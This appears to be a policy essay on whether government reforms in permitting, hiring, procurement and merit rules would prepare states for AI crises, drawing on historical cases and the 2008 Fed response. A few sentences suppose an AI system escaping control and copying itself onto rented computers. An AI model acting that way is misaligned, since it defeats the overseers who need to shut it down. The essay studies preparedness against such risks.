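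Permits would matter much less in the first weeks, because governments already waive them in emergencies. When part of the I-95 motorway collapsed in Pennsylvania, the state used emergency powers to rebuild it in 12 days, although officials had expected the work to take more than a year. Michigan Public reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly suspended permit and review requirements after the state's fires. Klein takes such cases as proof that normal procedures are too burdensome. They also suggest that those procedures wouldn't stop a government from building in an AI emergency. But these waivers work partly because plenty of engineers and contractors know how to build roads. Like emergency hiring exceptions, waivers can't supply expertise that a department lacks.

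Of the abundance agenda's reforms, housing reform is the least relevant to AI readiness. One San Francisco developer waited more than 500 days for a preliminary review of nearly 500 flats. That is a good reason to change the rules, but faster approval would not help contain a pathogen or an escaped AI system. Cheaper homes might eventually help laid-off office workers move to places with jobs.

Limits on court review are harder to judge. They could let an agency act sooner against a dangerous AI system, but they would also weaken a check on the agency's mistakes.

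### Whom does procedure protect?

Critics on the left think the abundance writers have forgotten why the procedures exist. In Sabin, Dillen and colleagues' *Seven Reactions to the "Permitting Reform" Debate*, the environmental lawyer Amy Laura Cahn describes public participation, environmental review and court oversight as tools that communities use to protect their land, water and homes. Watkins (2025), in *An Abundant Blindspot*, points out that the Hoover Dam took only about five years to build, but scores of workers died. He argues that poor and Indigenous communities suffered much of the harm from America's great building periods, and that companies that profit from scarcity are a bigger obstacle today than regulators.

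Klein replies that poor people also suffer when a state fails to build railways or clean energy, and that rich neighbourhoods can better afford the lawyers and lobbyists needed to take advantage of procedure. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, offers some support. After environmental review began, richer communities started getting more expensive highways than poorer ones for the first time. The timing doesn't prove that review caused the gap, and poorer communities might do no better with fewer rights to object. Liscow would limit lawsuits late in a project, while strengthening agencies and involving the public earlier. Klein admits he has no general answer to how people can have a say in projects without being able to block them.

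The critics also doubt that procedure causes most delays. Forrest Fleischman, a contributor to *Seven Reactions*, studied environmental reviews at the US Forest Service and found that the median review took about 4.3 months and that lawsuits affected fewer than 1 percent. Jamie Pleune, another contributor, and her colleagues examined more than 41,000 of the agency's decisions and found that 10 to 20 percent stalled, at the simplest level of review as well as the most demanding. She names staff shortages as one cause. Many of these decisions concerned routine work such as renewing recreation leases, so they are a poor guide to delays in building a railway.

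Supporters and critics of the abundance agenda partly agree on staffing. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog group, calls simpler environmental review a Trojan horse for deregulation, but it also wants agencies to have more capacity. A funder who cares about AI crises could support better staffing without taking a side on environmental review.

### Would faster permits speed up AI?

Permitting reform could even work against AI readiness. Klass and Appel (2025) report in *The Law of Energy Abundance* that AI data centres, new factories and electric transport are raising American electricity demand for the first time in decades, and that new supply isn't keeping pace. Easier permits for power plants and transmission lines would therefore help AI companies, among others. Some supporters want this. A reviewer of *Abundance* in City Journal warns that there will be no "Age of AI"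 without a broad political movement for building and innovation.

Congress has directly linked permitting reform to AI infrastructure. In November 2026 the Senate took up a bill to speed up permits for data centres and infrastructure (ABC News, *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections*, 2026). The version it passed on 19 November would also make data centres pay for energy costs (ABC News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, 2026). Geman (2026) writes in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* that the bill could transform how America builds energy infrastructure if it becomes law.

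How much such a law would speed up AI is hard to estimate. Faster permits could help with buildings and electricity, but not with the supply of chips. Some AI companies can already get quick approval. According to Watkins, Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants for a Meta data centre in 2025 without waiting for a judge's usual recommendation. If large companies can already hurry a regulator, general reform might help smaller builders more. But this is only one case, and Watkins opposes the decision.

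If extra computing power brought a dangerous AI system forward by six months, every other preparation would have six months less to take effect. But American officials might find it easier to inspect or shut down data centres at home than abroad. A funder who can't tell which effect is larger could pay for better government hiring and purchasing, which probably do much less to speed up AI, and leave permitting reform to donors who want more housing and clean energy.

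## Which reforms make government agencies work better, and by how much?

Hiring and purchasing are among the parts of government that economists can measure best. Thousands of offices buy the same medicines or deliver the same kind of mail, so researchers can compare what each office pays or how many mistakes it makes. Finding out whether a reform caused the difference is harder, since a well-run city might both adopt reforms early and deliver its mail on time. The most useful studies therefore use changes that the offices didn't choose, such as a law that applied only to offices above a certain size, or the sudden death of a manager.

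### How much depends on who does the work?

The largest of these studies, *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023), examined 16 million purchases of standard goods in Russia between 2011 and 2016. Russian purchasing officers' main job is to pay as little as possible while following the rules. The researchers used software to sort the contracts into narrow product types so that they could compare similar purchases.

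On average, each officer worked with about five organisations, such as schools and hospitals, and each organisation worked with about five officers. Suppose a hospital switches to a new officer and starts paying less for the same gloves. If the new officer's other clients also pay less than they used to, the officer is probably the reason. Best and colleagues used thousands of such switches to attribute 39 percent of the variation in prices to the officers and organisations doing the buying, roughly half to each.

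Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year. The 39 percent figure doesn't measure how much more bad buyers pay. Better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more suppliers to their auctions. Low prices tended to go with fewer problems such as delays and disputes, so these buyers don't seem to have saved money by accepting worse service.

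The study shows how much buyers differ, but it doesn't test a way to improve them. The 39 percent estimate is also less certain than it looks, because a 2017 version of the same research put the share at 60 percent. The study also leaves out services and construction, which vary too much for a simple comparison of prices.

Those purchases are closer to what a government would need in many emergencies. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) studied 122,533 US federal contracts for services and works from 2010 to 2015. The average contract was planned to take 244 days and took 486. Ninety-six federal bureaus managed these contracts, and the study measured each bureau's competence with a survey that asks employees to rate the overall quality of their unit's work.

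Researchers estimate that when a bureau's competence rises by one standard deviation, its contracts have 23 percent fewer days of delay, 29 percent lower cost overruns, and half as many renegotiations. Simply comparing agencies would have been misleading. NASA and the nuclear regulator had the highest competence ratings, but their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest, probably because NASA buys more complicated things. The researchers instead used changes in competence that followed the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and other office staff, because such deaths are close to random and can disrupt a bureau's work.

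This method assumes that a death affects contracts only by changing the bureau's competence. But if the person who died was managing a contract, it might run late however competent everyone else is. The typical bureau had more than 100 managers, so one person's contracts would usually be a small share of the total, though local branches were much smaller. The assumption matters a lot because the estimate is about ten times as large as the one from a simple comparison. The survey question is also a rough measure, since employees are rating their own work.

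Recent research on American roads also links higher staffing to much lower costs. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?* (Liscow 2026) reports a national survey in which 88 percent of state transport officials and 59 percent of contractors named understaffing as a concern. States with one more transport employee per 1,000 residents paid 26 percent less to resurface a mile of highway. That would be an enormous increase in staff, though. California, with about 39 million people, would have to hire some 39,000 more. States with more transport employees may also differ in other ways that keep costs down.

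The evidence from within California is more convincing. *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Slattery and Nober, 2025) uses data on individual engineers who work on the state's transport projects to study how much a good bureaucrat is worth when a few employees manage a lot of public money. Liscow told Statecraft that when an extra 1 percent of these engineers retire, costs rise by 4.5 percent. In 2026, Liscow estimated that this increase is about six times what the state would have spent on the engineers' pay and benefits. Project costs are also 14 percent lower with engineers and other professionals in the upper part of the quality range, according to ISCouncil's *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs w/ Cailin Slattery* (2025).

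These numbers seem high, but they have a plausible explanation. A state engineer plans the project, prepares it for bidding and checks the contractor's work, so one mistake can cost far more than a year's salary. Without enough engineers, a state hires consultants, who charge more per hour, have less reason to keep costs down and still need someone inside the department to direct them. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) report that many state transport departments are understaffed and so rely more on consultants. However, engineers choose when to retire, so bad management could both drive them out and raise costs.

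### Merit rules and political firing

If individual officials matter this much, choosing them better should improve an agency's work. The Pendleton Act of 1883 offers a rare test because it applied to some offices before others. Before the act, postal workers could lose their jobs because of an election. The act required competitive exams in post offices with at least 50 employees, which covered 23 large cities. In 1893 a presidential order extended the rules to 556 more cities.

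Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used records from 2,319 cities to compare delivery errors in reformed and unreformed ones. Clerks on the mail trains had counted the errors, so post offices couldn't hide their mistakes. Before the reform, errors in the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, errors fell by 15 to 20 percent in the reformed cities relative to the others. In the first group of reformed cities, each carrier also handled 8 to 10 percent more mail, and the cost of handling each item fell by 10 to 12 percent.

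The improvement seems to have come more from employees staying longer than from better recruits. In a typical year 18 percent of workers left, and the reform cut that by about 5 percentage points, mostly in presidential election years, when errors also fell most. New employees after the reform looked much like earlier ones in age, literacy and background, and five years later about half the staff in an average reformed office were still political appointees. People who had got their jobs through a party stayed longer too, so the exams can't be the whole explanation. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu says the researchers had initially thought merit selection might be driving the gains.

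Literacy and birthplace are crude signs of ability, so the reform may have improved hiring in ways the study's records don't show. The error counts include only mail sent between cities. The reformed cities were also larger than the rest, although the result holds when the researchers control for size and many other differences.

The same act had a less encouraging result in the customs service, which then collected more than half of federal revenue. Moreira and Pérez (2021) found in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* that the exams brought in better-qualified people. New employees in posts that required exams were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work and 9 points more likely to have had a professional job. Turnover over two years fell by 27 percent. But even after 20 years, the reformed districts didn't collect noticeably more revenue per dollar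 spent.

Part of the explanation may be that politicians got around the rules. The act exempted customs posts below a certain salary, and the share of employees in low-paid posts nearly doubled in the reformed districts. The act also let politicians keep choosing the head of each district, and some evidence suggests that these heads affected performance. In the published version of their paper, Moreira and Pérez call the rules' limited coverage the key reason the reform only partly succeeded. In the post office, by contrast, the rules covered every clerk and carrier in a reformed city.

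The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The act reached only 11 customs districts, too few for a precise estimate. Aneja and Xu point out that the customs study's margin of error includes an improvement as large as the one they found. Revenue per dollar is also a narrow measure, since a customs house could clear goods faster or apply the tariff more accurately without collecting more money.

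Both studies agree that the act reduced political turnover, but they differ a little on how. Aneja and Xu stress the protection it gave workers against arbitrary firing. Moreira and Pérez note that the act didn't give anyone tenure, and suggest that politicians had less reason to fire people once they couldn't give the vacancies to supporters. A modern reformer would want to know which explanation is right, because protecting people from dismissal can also protect those who do their jobs badly.

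The reform may also have had a political benefit. The number of openly partisan newspapers fell by about 9 percent in reformed cities, which Aneja and Xu read as a sign that local party machines had lost some power. This finding is much weaker than the one about delivery errors because the newspaper data include only one election before the reform.

### Does higher pay bring in better people?

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) describes a pay experiment run while Mexico's federal government was recruiting staff for a development programme in poor municipalities. The government advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The researchers assigned the salaries at random, so differences between applicants were probably due to pay.

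The higher salary attracted people who scored better on intelligence tests and had personality traits that employers tend to value. The researchers found no sign that it attracted people who cared less about public service, which is a common worry about higher pay. The higher salary also made people more likely to accept a job and made it easier to fill posts in less attractive places.

The Mexican experiment has a cleaner design than any of the other studies, but it measures recruitment, not how well the recruits later did their jobs. It shows that pay can attract stronger applicants, and the Russian and Californian research suggests that good officials save a lot of money. However, none of these studies follows a single reform from better recruits to better results. The customs study comes closest, and there the better recruits made no measurable difference.

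The evidence for keeping experienced staff is somewhat stronger. Lower turnover was associated with fewer errors in the post office, and retirements raised costs in California. Higher pay might also help keep staff, since Liscow reports that public-sector pay has fallen behind private-sector pay. A state would probably save money by keeping its best engineers a few more years, even if it had to pay them much more.

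### Discretion, monitoring and cooperation

Pahlka argues that American officials have too little room for judgement. The best-known statistical support for that idea is Rasul and Rogger's *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), which combined independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria with a survey of management at the agencies responsible. Agencies that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that used more incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

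An earlier version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* reports that 38 percent of the projects never started. It estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with 14 percent lower completion rates. The suggested explanation is that officials have many tasks, so rewarding one can draw effort away from the others. Managers also based some rewards on their own opinions of staff, which can encourage officials to please the manager instead of finishing the project.

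These are correlations, unlike the results on pay in Mexico. Agencies may give more freedom to officials who already do good work and watch more closely when projects are in trouble, so management may partly be a response to performance. Results from Nigerian public works also may not apply to an American federal agency. Decarolis and colleagues didn't find a clear negative effect of incentives in US bureaus, and suggest that incentives may work differently where institutions are stronger.

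The Nigerian result is compatible with the one from the post office, where taking away discretion improved the service, because the two involve different kinds of discretion. The Pendleton Act limited politicians' freedom to hire and fire, while Rasul and Rogger studied officials' freedom in doing their work. A government could restrict politicians' freedom and expand officials', which is roughly what many civil-service reformers want, although no study here tests the two changes together.

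How much freedom an official should have may also depend on how good the official is. Best and colleagues found this when Russia introduced a preference for domestic goods. If a bidder offering foreign goods won against at least one bidder offering domestic goods, the government paid only 85 percent of the winning bid. The least effective quarter of government buyers then paid 12 percent less than before, probably because the rule encouraged local firms to enter auctions with few bidders. The most effective quarter saved 0.7 percent, and some of the best buyers paid more. So applying one rule to every agency can help weak agencies while doing little for strong ones, or even making them less effective.

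Too much paperwork may have a similar effect on suppliers. In Liscow's data, US states' standard road-building contracts average 165 pages, and every additional 50 pages is associated with 10 percent higher costs. Each additional bidder is associated with 8 percent lower costs. Long contracts may put off smaller firms, but complicated projects might also need longer contracts and attract fewer bidders.

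Decarolis and colleagues suspect that cooperation within an office matters more than individual skill or incentives. Buying something complicated takes technical, legal and commercial knowledge, and one person rarely has all three. If they are right, training and certifying individual purchasing officers won't be enough, and a reformer would also have to change how the office organises its work. But their evidence for this is only suggestive, because they used employee deaths to estimate the effect of competence as a whole, and that method can't separate cooperation from skill.

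### From routine work to emergencies

All of these studies measure routine work or recruitment for it. Postal clerks sorted letters every day, and purchasing officers could learn from thousands of earlier auctions. In an AI crisis, officials might have to deal with a new kind of problem using powers they have never used, and the studies can't show how well a reformed agency would do that. None of them covers Britain, and the best evidence on American merit hiring is more than a century old.

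Even if the results carried over, the gains would help most with slower problems. The average federal contract in the study by Decarolis and colleagues ran about 242 days late, so cutting the delay by 23 percent would save roughly eight weeks. That would be useful to a department spending several years replacing its cryptography, but would do little in the first week of a cyber attack.

The same is true of a surge in unemployment claims. If the 100 examiners in the earlier example became 10 percent more productive, as the mail carriers did, they could handle 2,200 of the 20,000 claims arriving each week instead of 2,000, but simpler rules would help far more.

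The findings about turnover are probably the most relevant to a crisis. Post offices improved most in election years, when new politicians would otherwise have replaced many of the staff. Decarolis and colleagues argue that competent bureaus depend less on particular people and suffer less when one of them dies. An AI crisis could easily begin just after a change of government, and an agency that had kept its experienced staff would at least know its systems and suppliers. But losing a colleague is a familiar disruption, and a new kind of emergency would require more than the ability to cope with it.

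Some routine skills could even be the wrong ones in a crisis. A good buyer in Russia gets a low price by attracting more suppliers to an auction, which takes time. In a biological crisis, an officer might rightly pay double to get protective equipment the same day. On the price measure that Best and colleagues use, that officer would rank among the worst buyers in the country.

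## Did more capable states handle earlier technological shocks better?

Past encounters with dangerous new technology can show how governments cope with unfamiliar problems, which studies of mail sorting and purchasing can't. Steamboat boilers, the drug thalidomide and the year 2000 computer bug each allow a comparison between stronger and weaker responses. Covid-19 lets researchers compare far more governments because nearly every country faced it at once, although it was not a technological shock.

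### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats carried a fast-growing number of people on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the early nineteenth century. Their boilers sometimes exploded, and at first hardly anyone understood why. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved, among other things, a popular belief that water inside a boiler broke down and released hydrogen, which then exploded. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994) reports that few people working on the rivers heard about the results.

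Congress passed its first boiler law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, in July 1838, three months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The federal government had no boiler inspectors, and the law didn't create a service to employ any. Instead, a boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint someone to examine the boilers, then paid that person five dollars. The act set no standard for a safe boiler and relied mostly on the fear of punishment. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could get up to ten years' hard labour, and courts would presume negligence whenever a boiler burst.

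The law professor Mashaw (2008) explains why this failed. Judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who wanted to be inspectors. Boats travelled long distances, so owners could choose the most lenient inspector along the route. Juries were unwilling to convict a careless engineer of manslaughter. In the law's first ten years, prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine, and six of those convicted escaped some or all of their penalty. Congress had also made technical mistakes, such as telling crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, which may have caused explosions in some conditions.

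In August 1852 Congress created a proper inspection service for passenger steamboats. Nine supervising inspectors ran it, and local inspectors received a salary instead of fees from owners. They tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure, and could refuse a boat its certificate or take away an engineer's licence. The service started quickly. The Senate confirmed the first seven supervisors within a week, and by 2 November they had agreed on the forms and first rules local inspectors needed. In 1856 the service inspected 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers.

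Official figures from 1857 put deaths at 1,571 in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier number to adjust for this still leaves it about two and a half times the later one.

A bigger problem is that steamboats were getting safer anyway. Langlois and colleagues calculated explosions and deaths in relation to the distance that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. Averaging their yearly rates for five years on either side of each law gives this pattern:

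| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–38, up to the first law | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10 | 83 |
| 1848–52, up to the second law | 8 | 105 |
| 1853–57, after the second law | 2 | 19 |

The death rate fell by two-thirds after the weak 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no significant effect once their statistical model allowed for the long-term trend and for the age and crowding of the boats. In the same model, the 1852 law was associated with roughly two-thirds fewer explosions.

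Even that may give the inspectors too much credit. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because a boat's pumps stopped when its engine did and the boilers ran low on water. In the years just before 1852, many boats adopted a separate pump that kept working while they were docked. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and found that the expected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The inspectors probably brought forward an improvement that would mostly have come later. They also had failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the trouble over one safety device that the Treasury introduced after the act.

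Bringing safer boilers forward by several years still saved many lives. But the case is better evidence for competent inspection of a particular technology than for reforming government in general. Federal politicians still gave jobs to their friends when Congress created a specialist body in 1852, 31 years before the Pendleton Act, yet that body was working within months. Deciding to create it took much longer, as Congress had first considered a boiler law in 1824.

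### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in October 1957. The company considered it safe because animal studies had not found a lethal dose, but nobody had tested it on pregnant animals, according to BBVA OpenMind. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. West Germany had no official review comparable to the American one, so the company could sell the drug without first persuading a government scientist that it was safe.

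In the United States, manufacturers had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a drug's safety before they could sell it. Grünenthal's American partner, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor who had joined the agency a month earlier. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes her as one of a handful of medical officers.

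Kelsey thought the company's claims were too good to be true and its evidence too thin. The agency had 60 days to review an application but could extend the review by telling the company that the application was incomplete, which Kelsey did repeatedly. She also learned of a harmful side effect the company hadn't mentioned. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the company complained to her superiors and badgered her with calls and memos as the review stretched past a year. Meanwhile, doctors abroad were noticing babies born with severe defects. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* recounts how the paediatrician Widukind Lenz was asking parents in Germany whether the mother had taken the drug. Thalidomide came off the German market in November 1961.

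Thalidomide harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany and 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The American number may be too low, since WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) describes several dozen Americans with similar birth defects. Even so, that is far fewer than the roughly 8,000 cases the United States would have had at the German rate, given that its population was about three times West Germany's.

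Americans escaped the serious harm that thalidomide did in West Germany, Britain and Canada because the United States had a specific legal power to keep a drug off the market and an expert who used it well. The general quality of administration doesn't explain the difference, since none of the other three countries was badly run.

General capacity did matter, through Kelsey herself. No formal rules specified what data a company had to submit, so much depended on the reviewer's judgement. The agency had hired Kelsey, who had the right training, and her superiors did not overrule her when the company complained. A less qualified reviewer with the same legal power might have approved the drug in the first 60 days.

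Kelsey was also lucky with the timing. She didn't know about the birth defects when she first held up the application, and her delay protected Americans because evidence of the harm then arrived from countries where people were already taking the drug. If the company had applied in the United States first, there would have been no foreign cases to learn from. American regulators will rarely have that advantage with AI, because companies based in the United States develop many of the most capable systems.

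The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. If thalidomide had turned out to be harmless, a year of requests for more paperwork would look like the rigidity that Pahlka complains about. Hardly anyone remembers the equally cautious reviewers who held up useful drugs, so this case can't show whether slow, careful review does more good than harm overall.

### The year 2000 problem

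Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900, which could disrupt anything from pension payments to power stations. Unlike boiler explosions or birth defects, this problem had a known cause and a fixed deadline, and programmers had been aware of it for decades.

American government and business spent roughly $100 billion on Y2K repairs, including more than $8 billion by federal agencies. In 1998 President Clinton put one official, John Koskinen, in charge of a council that coordinated the agencies and worked with industries such as banking and electricity. Britain set up Action 2000 to warn smaller firms and check that essential services would be ready.

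Both countries had only scattered failures. One of the more serious was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Countries such as Italy and Russia started their Y2K repairs later than the United States and Britain and spent far less, but they too had few serious failures. This may be because they relied less on computers and could use corrected software that foreign suppliers had already paid to develop. Some organisations could wait for a system to fail and then fix it. The danger may also have been smaller than people feared. It's hard to say how much of the American and British spending was necessary, because we don't know what would have happened without the repairs.

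For a funder, a lack of serious failures is therefore poor evidence that preparation worked. The closest AI-related comparison is the replacement of weakened cryptography, which also requires agencies to list their systems, test them and meet a deadline. But waiting for something to break would be much more dangerous with cryptography, because an attacker can look for the one system that nobody has fixed, whereas date faults occur at random.

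The American effort also shows that such capacity can fade within a generation. Federal agencies had to inventory their computer systems before 2000, but GAO's later cryptography audit found that they lacked good processes for making inventories. A funder who pays for an emergency repair programme may not get lasting improvements in administration.

### What Covid-19 showed about capacity and trust

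Covid-19 is a better test in one respect, because researchers can compare many countries, including those that did unexpectedly well or badly. The 177-country study by Bollyky and colleagues is probably the best of the large comparisons. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and outcomes, using estimates of infections and deaths up to September 2021 that were corrected for cases that official counts missed.

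The researchers adjusted for conditions such as income and age, then tested 28 further factors one at a time. They set a strict standard for significance because testing so many factors will turn up some patterns by chance. Neither the World Bank's government effectiveness score nor an index of state fragility met that standard for infections or for deaths.

Trust was a much better predictor of infections. The strongest predictor was trust between people, measured by the share who say that most people can be trusted. The researchers' model implies that there would have been about 40 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of this trust. The same calculation for trust in government gives about 13 percent. Both estimates hold only if trust caused the difference, which the researchers say their study can't establish.

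Trust could plausibly have reduced infections. People who trust the government may be more willing to follow its advice, and people who trust each other may expect their neighbours to do the same. Vaccination rates were also higher in more trusting countries, at least among those rich enough to have plenty of vaccine. But trust had no association with the share of infected people who died, and about 60 percent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

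LSE's *When we talk about state capacity to deal with Covid* (2022) similarly reports that, among the countries experts had rated best prepared, those with more trust between people had lower excess mortality. However, the Nordic countries are prominent in that group, and their heavy welfare spending may have helped.

Other studies did find that countries with more effective governments fared better in the pandemic. *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* (Bosancianu, Hilbig and colleagues, 2020) links both government effectiveness and trust to fewer deaths. *Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) also links effectiveness to lower mortality. *Covid-19 and the state* (2021) concludes that, other things being equal, the pandemic hit countries with less effective states harder.

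One reason for the disagreement, raised by Stoto and colleagues, is that capable governments count more of their dead and so look worse than they are. *Governance in Crisis* lists 1.4 reported deaths per 100,000 people in Nigeria and 364 in the United States, and missing records probably explain much of the gap. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that countries with more effective governments had more complete data. Bollyky and colleagues tried to correct for this, but their estimates for countries with poor records depend heavily on a model.

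The result also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the better-prepared countries had more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 the correlation had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so the better-prepared countries had fewer deaths. The virus struck several western European countries hard before it reached much of eastern Europe, so the early numbers may have reflected where it arrived first. This doesn't explain the result from Bollyky and colleagues, though, since their data run to September 2021.

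How a study treats income probably affects its results too, since rich countries tend to have capable governments. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income before testing government effectiveness. If capable government helped make those countries rich, this would hide part of its benefit. The approach is still reasonable for a funder, because a grant for better hiring won't make Britain or the United States much richer. The funder needs to know whether one rich country does better than another because its government works better.

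Comparisons within a single country come closer to answering the question, because places that share a national government are more alike than, say, Nigeria and the United States. *State capacity and COVID-19 responses* finds fewer excess deaths in American states with higher capacity. *State capacity impact on COVID-19 mortality in Brazil* reports fewer deaths in areas where health managers had more schooling. But American states also differed sharply in their politics, which affected how many people got vaccinated, and Brazilian areas with better-educated managers may have been better off in other ways.

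Together, these studies suggest that capable government probably saved some lives during the pandemic. The effect is hard to detect in international comparisons, so it was probably smaller or less consistent than reformers might hope.

Specific abilities may have mattered more than general ones. LSE's *Test and trace, early short lockdowns and well-funded healthcare* (2021) describes the ability to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected as possibly the most important influence on excess mortality. Its main example is Taiwan, which was good at this. But specific preparation helps only if it suits the emergency. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The same government then bought vaccines early through a new specialist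 team, the Vaccine Taskforce. The Economics Observatory sensibly concludes that there is no single state capacity, since a country can be good at one function and bad at another.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The technological cases all moved slowly. Congress took 28 years to create a working steamboat inspection service, and thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for four years before it came off the market. Organisations had decades to prepare for the year 2000. An AI crisis could require action within hours, so a government might not have time to learn from a failed law and pass a second one, as Congress did after 1838. The 2008 financial crisis was closer in speed, since officials sometimes had only a weekend to act.

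These cases are also famous, and people tend to remember technologies that killed many people or that an official stopped. A fairer test would be to take every technology that worried governments in some period, including those that turned out to be harmless, and check whether more capable states made better decisions. The Covid studies avoid this problem because they include countries regardless of how well they did. But a pandemic would be a good guide to only some AI crises, such as a biological attack, and a poor guide to others, such as an AI system that copies itself onto rented computers.

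Wealth, trust and capacity also tend to go together, so it's hard to tell which would help most in a crisis. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted each other less tended to have more corruption and inequality. If honest administration builds trust, civil-service reform could help in an emergency even though effectiveness scores don't predict the results. Merit hiring might reduce corruption, for instance, and less corrupt countries had fewer infections. If trust leads to honest administration instead, a grant for reform would help much less.

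How much public trust matters will also depend on the crisis. During a pandemic, a government needs millions of people to stay at home, get tested or accept a vaccine, and it would need much the same after a biological attack. In the loss-of-control case, it would mainly need a few AI developers and computing companies to share information and shut down machines. In the first few days, public trust would matter much less than whether officials knew whom to call and had the legal power to give orders.

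## What did independent agencies do well and badly in the 2008 financial crisis?

In the 2008 financial crisis, officials had days, and sometimes hours, to keep large firms from failing. Independent agencies did much of this work. These are public bodies that make many decisions without a president's or minister's approval, and their leaders usually have some protection from dismissal. The most important was the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, which has a board of governors in Washington and 12 regional banks. The Fed acted quickly once the panic began, but it and other agencies had allowed much of the danger to build up.

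### The tools the Fed already had

The Fed's broadest emergency power was section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which dates from 1932. In "unusual and exigent circumstances", the board could let the regional banks lend to individuals, partnerships and corporations (Federal Reserve, *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*). Borrowers had to offer collateral, meaning assets the Fed could keep if they didn't repay. Before the 2008 crisis, the Fed had made no such loan since the 1930s. Congress loosened the collateral rules in 1991. After the September 2001 attacks, some observers wanted the Fed to use the power for airlines, but it didn't (Minneapolis Fed, 2008).

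The Fed used currency swap lines to get dollars to banks abroad, which mattered because many European banks had borrowed dollars to buy American mortgage investments. The Fed gave a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and both agreed to reverse the trade later at the same exchange rate. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own banks and took the loss if they failed to repay. The Fed opened the first lines in December 2007 and eventually had them with 14 central banks, which at the peak had borrowed more than $580 billion.

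The Fed could also pay for all this without waiting for Congress to approve funds, because it lends by crediting the borrower's bank with newly created money. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that only the fear of inflation limited how much the Fed could lend. The Fed's total assets grew from about $900 billion in early September 2008 to more than $2.2 trillion by the end of the year.

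### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns was an investment bank that relied heavily on very short-term loans, and in March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them. According to the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, the firm would have had to file for bankruptcy on the morning of Friday 14 March. Before the market opened, the New York Fed lent it $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, against $13.8 billion of collateral. Bear Stearns repaid the loan on Monday with $4 million in interest.

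The loan kept Bear Stearns in business through the weekend. On Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm, but it didn't want to take on all of the firm's mortgage investments, so the Fed agreed to finance a new company that would hold about $30 billion of them. When the deal closed in June, the New York Fed lent that company $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion (New York Fed 2008). The Fed also started lending directly to other investment banks that March, which the Congressional Research Service called a major departure from past policy.

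In September the same kind of run hit Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. Officials spent a weekend looking for a buyer, but the most likely one, Barclays, couldn't get the British approvals it needed in time. The Fed didn't finance a rescue, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September.

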